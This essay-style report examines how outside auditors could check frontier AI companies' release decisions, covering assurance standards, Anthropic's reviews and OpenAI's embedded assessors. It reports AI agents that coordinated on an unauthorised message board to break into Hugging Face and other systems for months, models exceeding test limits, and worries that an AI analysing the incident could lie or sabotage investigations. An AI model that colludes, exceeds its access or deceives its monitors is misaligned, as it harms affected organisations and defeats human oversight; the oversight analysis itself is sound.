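Jonas Schuett, one of Homewood's co-authors, has argued that developers of advanced AI need an internal audit function, partly so that the board understands the risks more accurately. Internal auditors know the company well and can start work within days of a launch, but senior managers can influence them, and outsiders may not believe their findings. Homewood and colleagues suggest an internal review before the external one, so that the company can fix problems early. The external auditor should still ask for the internal report, because a control that Marlow repaired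 last week was not working when the company launched Finch.

No single type of outside firm has all the necessary skills. The large accounting firms know how to test compliance but have little experience of advanced AI, while the reverse is true of organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining them. For Finch, accountants could trace the approvals and AI specialists could check whether the test report supported its conclusions.

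The auditor will probably depend on the company for access and payment. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026) that this can create a conflict of interest. An auditor that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, although it also risks its reputation if it overlooks an obvious failure.

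### Which standards can an auditor borrow?

An auditor of Marlow could use existing methods. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance engagements other than financial audits, covers how to plan the work, gather evidence and word a conclusion. COSO's internal control framework, which many companies use for their financial reporting, covers matters such as who has authority, how information reaches them and whether anyone monitors the controls. Technology companies also commission SOC 2 reports on security, which cover either the design of controls on a particular date or how they operated over a period.

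These standards help an auditor check whether Marlow followed its rule that the chief executive must see the test results. They do not specify what the tests should include or which results should prevent a release. The auditor has to take those criteria from Marlow's own framework, and Marlow can make them lenient.

ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the subject because it sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibilities and conducts internal audits. But a certificate covers the management system and does not confirm that a particular release was safe or properly approved. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes a newer scheme from the British Standards Institution that assesses how well an organisation manages the risks of a specific AI product. That scheme could cover more of Finch's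 release, but it is not specific to models that can break into well-protected systems.

Work on more specialised standards has only recently begun. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (June 2026) invited companies, researchers and others to help develop a risk management framework for the most advanced models, including those that could create cyber threats. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define what counts as an adequate AI audit.

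Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with other companies on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It does not appear to have launched yet.

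Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planned body would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, but nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new body would have. A Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would specify how companies must carry out their existing safety promises. Strict specifications could solve the problem of vague wording, but the companies would be writing them for audits they themselves have to pass.

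Some audits may begin before any of these standards exist. On 3 December, the six companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor who started by the end of December could therefore spend the first month without those standards to test against. The auditor's stated task would be to monitor model safety, which does not necessarily include checking who approves a release.

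### How sure can the auditor be?

Auditors usually offer one of two levels of confidence. With limited assurance, they report that they found nothing to suggest the company had broken its rules. With reasonable assurance, they have gathered enough evidence to state that the company followed its rules in all important respects. Neither level guarantees that the company followed its rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that extend this scale. The costs in the table are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

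| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can learn about a decision | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The official reporting lines, from documents and interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | How staff made decisions, from release checklists, records of escalated problems and wider interviews | Problems outside her sample, and long-running concealment |
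| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Major decisions as they happen, with continuous access to internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, checked by several independent teams with unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

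An auditor needs to work at AAL-2 or higher to give an opinion on decision rights, because at AAL-1 she relies largely on what the company tells her. At AAL-2 she could write, in the paper's example, that she had "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". She would probably catch a backdated form if she had the server logs. But she would still assume that the company was not actively deceiving her, so she might miss exceptions that an executive kept off the record. In January 2026 the paper estimated that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if companies invested heavily in it.

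For Finch, the auditor could give a mixed opinion. The chief executive had the authority to approve the release and did so before launch, and the head of security properly used her right of delay. But Marlow did not repeat all its tests on the build it shipped, it met one condition nine days late, and its rules set no deadline for sending evidence to the committee. Separate findings would show Marlow what to fix, which a single grade such as "mostly compliant" would not.

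An audit after a launch could still affect the next one. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could delay certain actions until it complies in the most important areas. For example, Marlow might agree not to release a more capable model until it had set the missing deadline. Without such a commitment, the chief executive could read the report and change nothing.

### Why a sound procedure does not prove a sound decision

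Suppose the auditor had found no failures. The right people had read the right documents in time, the committee had questioned the head of testing in private, and Marlow had met every condition. Finch might still have helped someone attack the water company, because none of the tests covered the kind of equipment water companies use. An auditor who checks approvals might not notice that nobody had thought to test for this.

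The attack doesn't prove that the decision was bad either. If Marlow had good reason to put the chance of such an attack at 1% and accepted that risk for the sake of large benefits to defenders, it may just have been unlucky. Similarly, a chief executive who skipped every test may have avoided harm only by luck. The auditor should therefore judge the decision by what people knew on launch day, not by the later attack.

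The auditor can check some of the substance of a decision as well as the procedure. At AAL-2 she would repeat some of Marlow's tests to see whether she got the same results, and she could ask an outside specialist whether the evidence supported the conclusions. If the chief executive wrote that Finch's safeguards were "very hard to defeat" when testers had beaten them in an afternoon, she can report that his reasons contradict his evidence.

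She can't check in the same way whether a 1% chance of a major attack was worth taking, because that depends on how much weight Marlow gives to its customers, its revenue and the people an attack would hurt. If Marlow set a limit in advance, she can check whether the release stayed within it. But if its rules let the chief executive accept any risk that remains after safeguards, as OpenAI's do, he could accept a 20% chance of a major attack and the release would still pass a compliance review.

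## What have outside reviews found so far?

Outside reviewers have tested many AI models but have rarely looked at how companies decide to release them. No published review appears to follow a model with dangerous cyber capabilities from its test results to the person who approved its release.

| What reviewers examine | Example | What readers can learn about a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| A model | AISI's and Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra | Some of the evidence the company could have used |
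| A risk argument | Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Whether the company's stated reasons hold up |
| An incident | METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI | What went wrong, and sometimes why nobody stopped it |
| The decision process | Anthropic's annual compliance review | Whether people took the steps the policy requires |

### Why model tests reveal little about decisions

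OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, those tests covered hacking and deception, among other risks. Such results can change a release decision, but the testers may never learn who read them or what that person decided.

Until recently, outside testers also often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing that version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. It concludes that outside testers need to work inside AI companies. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion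 because it wanted to do that work itself, but the attack is good evidence for it.

Outside testing can also cause incidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its testing partners had found cases of models acting beyond the intended limits of a test. Well before it decides on a release, a company therefore needs someone with the authority to approve and stop outside tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls outside assessment of advanced models "relatively nascent" and says few groups can do it rigorously and securely. The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, but those companies' critics also complain about the shortage of assessors.

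### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge Anthropic's conclusions.

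The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each find that the redactions are that serious, so the two executives can't avoid a review just by insisting that they redacted nothing important. They have more influence over the first condition, because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

That condition may soon matter, because the policy requires a new report within six months of the August one. Anthropic said in November that it had reached the threshold, based on its expectations for future models, though it had just judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. The new report might not need an outside review if it covers only Mythos 5.2 and older models, but it would need one if it covered a model above the threshold and Anthropic heavily redacted the report.

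The LTBT can also ask for a review when neither condition holds. This partly addresses GovAI's complaints that version 3.0 made outside review available only in narrow circumstances and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". But these reviews may be private, so the public might never learn the findings.

To choose a reviewer, Anthropic must consult its board and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. Their organisation, the people doing the review and those people's superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors also must not be related to anyone who works there.

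Anthropic gives the reviewers the report, redacting only what it must for legal reasons. They judge its evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risks. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

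Reviewers' comments can arrive after a model has been released. The board and the trust usually receive a report after the two executives have approved it. Reviewers get it within a week of the board and the trust, and then have 30 days to comment. Suppose the executives approve a report on 1 March, send it to the board the next day, and release a model on 3 March. If the reviewers receive the report on 9 March and take the full 30 days, their comments will appear on 8 April, five weeks after the release. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

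In October 2025, METR reviewed an early Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and broadly agreed that the risk was very low. METR was assessing Anthropic's argument, which is different from checking who approved a release.

Anthropic calls outside review an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with such organisations, which would show there is demand.

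### The yearly check on Anthropic's procedures

Anthropic has also promised a review that is closer to an audit of decisions. About once a year, it must commission an outside reviewer to assess whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. The reviewer does not assess whether the results were good.

Such a reviewer could check whether the chief executive and the RSO both approved the August Risk Report, whether they sent the board their colleagues' criticism along with the conclusions, and whether at least 200 employees received the full text. These steps leave dated records, so the reviewer would not have to rely on Anthropic's word.

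Anthropic does not appear to have published the findings of a compliance review, and version 3.4 of its policy does not require it to. The policy expressly gives the LTBT a say in who reviews Risk Reports, but not in who carries out compliance reviews. Anthropic could therefore choose the compliance reviewer itself and keep an unfavourable result private.

Even a perfect review result would reveal little about the cyber releases, because the policy has no cyber threshold. A reviewer could check whether the RSO approved the later releases of Fable and Mythos, if these count as "relevant" decisions under the policy. But in September, Anthropic relaxed its restriction on Fable helping the public look for software flaws, and a reviewer could not judge whether that decision complied with the policy, because the policy has no rule on when Fable may give such help.

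### What METR and Redwood could see at OpenAI

The most thorough outside investigation so far examined OpenAI's agents, not its managers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, found that the agents had planned the attack on Hugging Face together, using a message board that nobody had authorised. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

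OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers first had two days at OpenAI's offices and then returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

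The outside reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They had not seen the model lie in its analysis, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying they were "not confident" they would have noticed if it had.

Gullibility in the AI analysis caused more trouble. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' reasoning often swayed it. So an agent that wrote down a plausible excuse for breaking into a system could make the break-in look more innocent to the model checking its work. Greenblatt said the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He expects future investigations to be harder because models may start trying to sabotage them.

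Despite these problems, the researchers wrote 91 pages, to the 38 in OpenAI's own report, and gave the fullest public account of what the agents did. That is a strong result for a few days on site, and OpenAI deserves some credit for letting them in when no law required it.

The investigation was much less suited to identifying who was responsible. Its one-week scope left out most of the period in which managers could have noticed the escape, as well as earlier decisions, such as who approved running the test without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's report covered the whole two months in less depth, but thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found little reflection in it on decision-making or safety culture.

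To fill that gap, an investigator would need OpenAI's approval records for the test, the alerts its monitors sent, and the messages of the staff who received those alerts. These files would probably be easier to read than the output of 1,200 agents, but OpenAI would have more reason to withhold them because they could embarrass particular managers or help California's lawsuit.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

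In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with agreed models and periods | Two reports, after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions |
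| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records | Terms not described in OpenAI's summary of METR's task |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, from early December | One report, with nothing on models that only OpenAI's staff use |

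Apollo has deeper access than most outside testers have had. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can study the code and data behind a training run and the rewards the model received. It can also question versions of the model from partway through training. This could show whether training rewarded bad behavior, which a tester with only the finished model would have to guess.

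METR can choose its own priorities and tests within the selected training run. It had proposed a much wider survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". According to the newsletter thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as its example. METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but have not settled what it will cover.

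thezvi points out that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If the chief executive approved a model before the Safety Advisory Group reviewed it, all four assessors could finish their work without finding out.

OpenAI says that it and Transluce plan to carry out a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. The assessment would include information on how test results inform release decisions, but the two have not finalised the details. Transluce could then compare OpenAI's test results with what the company's leaders were told. It would also need dated approvals to establish who made the release decisions.

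### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

The agreements fall short of employee-like access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce had no obvious reason to understate the access it had obtained, so its judgment is more persuasive than an outside critic's.

Unlike employees, who can usually ask a colleague what happened, Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. The assessors also can't read internal Slack messages.

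OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with these assessors, said they would get access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has good reason to be cautious, since each additional person with access to unreleased models increases the risk of theft. Even some employees would not have access to everything.

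Those reasons justify background checks and secure computers more than they justify letting OpenAI choose which employees an assessor interviews. OpenAI could protect its model weights and still let an assessor interview any employee in a locked room. It could also have explained in November why it was offering less than Altman had promised. According to ITPro, OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for independent assessment but not for employee-like access.

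Some of the strongest criticism comes from three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw assessors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that no one had a good answer when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge.

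Dismissed employees may judge a company harshly, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. But they could make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

Apollo may publish what it learns by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about a model. Apollo can report the case, subject to redaction, if it finds the warning and the manager's reply in a file it may use. If it has only the engineer's account, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation.

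The rule gives OpenAI some protection against rumours, which is fair, but it also lets the company block a true account by saying nothing. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

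OpenAI may also refuse to give Apollo information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to check because an unfavourable document may also contain a trade secret, and Apollo can't assess a document it hasn't seen.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may say publicly whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, so readers would learn if OpenAI had refused a request for, say, the approval record of a particular test.

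The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit, because a warning before release could still change the decision to release a model. Under the agreement, the public could learn about problems in Astra but not in a successor that OpenAI planned to launch the following month.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. The committee will therefore have evidence about OpenAI's models that has not passed through the chief executive's office. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an unreleased model, the committee could stop the release, though outsiders might not find out why.

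### What governance grades measure

Some organisations compare AI companies without internal access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which experts grade companies using public documents and answers to a questionnaire. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI came second with a C.

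The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had commissioned outside safety tests before releasing a particular model. In its answer, published in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

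A grader can tell from that answer that outsiders had a chance to find problems before the launch, but not whether the person who approved o3 had read their results or even waited for them. OpenAI wrote the answer, and an outsider could confirm only the parts that the testers or the company had published.

A grade based on documents can also favor the wrong company. Marlow, the imaginary developer of Finch, could publish a detailed rule giving its board committee a veto, but send the committee the evidence at midnight before each launch. A rival might have a careful committee that meets every week but that its public framework doesn't mention. Marlow would probably get the better grade for governance, even though its rival makes better decisions.

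Grades are still useful because they judge every company on the same questions, including those that admit no outside assessors. A poor grade can embarrass a company into publishing a missing rule, which an auditor could later test. But the 2025 grades came before every cyber release discussed here, so they don't cover how OpenAI or Anthropic handled their 2026 decisions.

### Who chooses the reviewer, and who has to act?

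OpenAI chose its four assessors, and each member of Transluce's team needs its approval. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of what assessors examine. Having OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee choose the assessors would be a modest improvement, much as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves its reviewers. The company would still run the security checks but could not quietly choose a lenient assessor.

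Payment matters too, though perhaps less than access. Transluce and its staff are taking no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. But Transluce hopes to return in 2027 for the longer assessment, and it may still have a reason to avoid a dispute with OpenAI, which can decide not to invite it.

Goodfire is the least independent of the four. It mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work. The newsletter also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer makes it awkward for Goodfire to criticise OpenAI. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, because engineers can benefit from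 advice even if the adviser isn't impartial.

Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. None of the published terms requires OpenAI to delay a release because of an assessor's findings. Anthropic's policy calls for recommendations from reviewers but does not require the company to follow them, or even to reply.

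A reasonable argument against giving reviewers a veto is that they might misunderstand a test and that nobody has chosen them to run the company. OpenAI could instead promise that before it releases a model, the chief executive will answer each serious finding about it in writing and send the answer to the SSC. He could still reject a finding, but the committee would see his reasons while it could still stop the launch.
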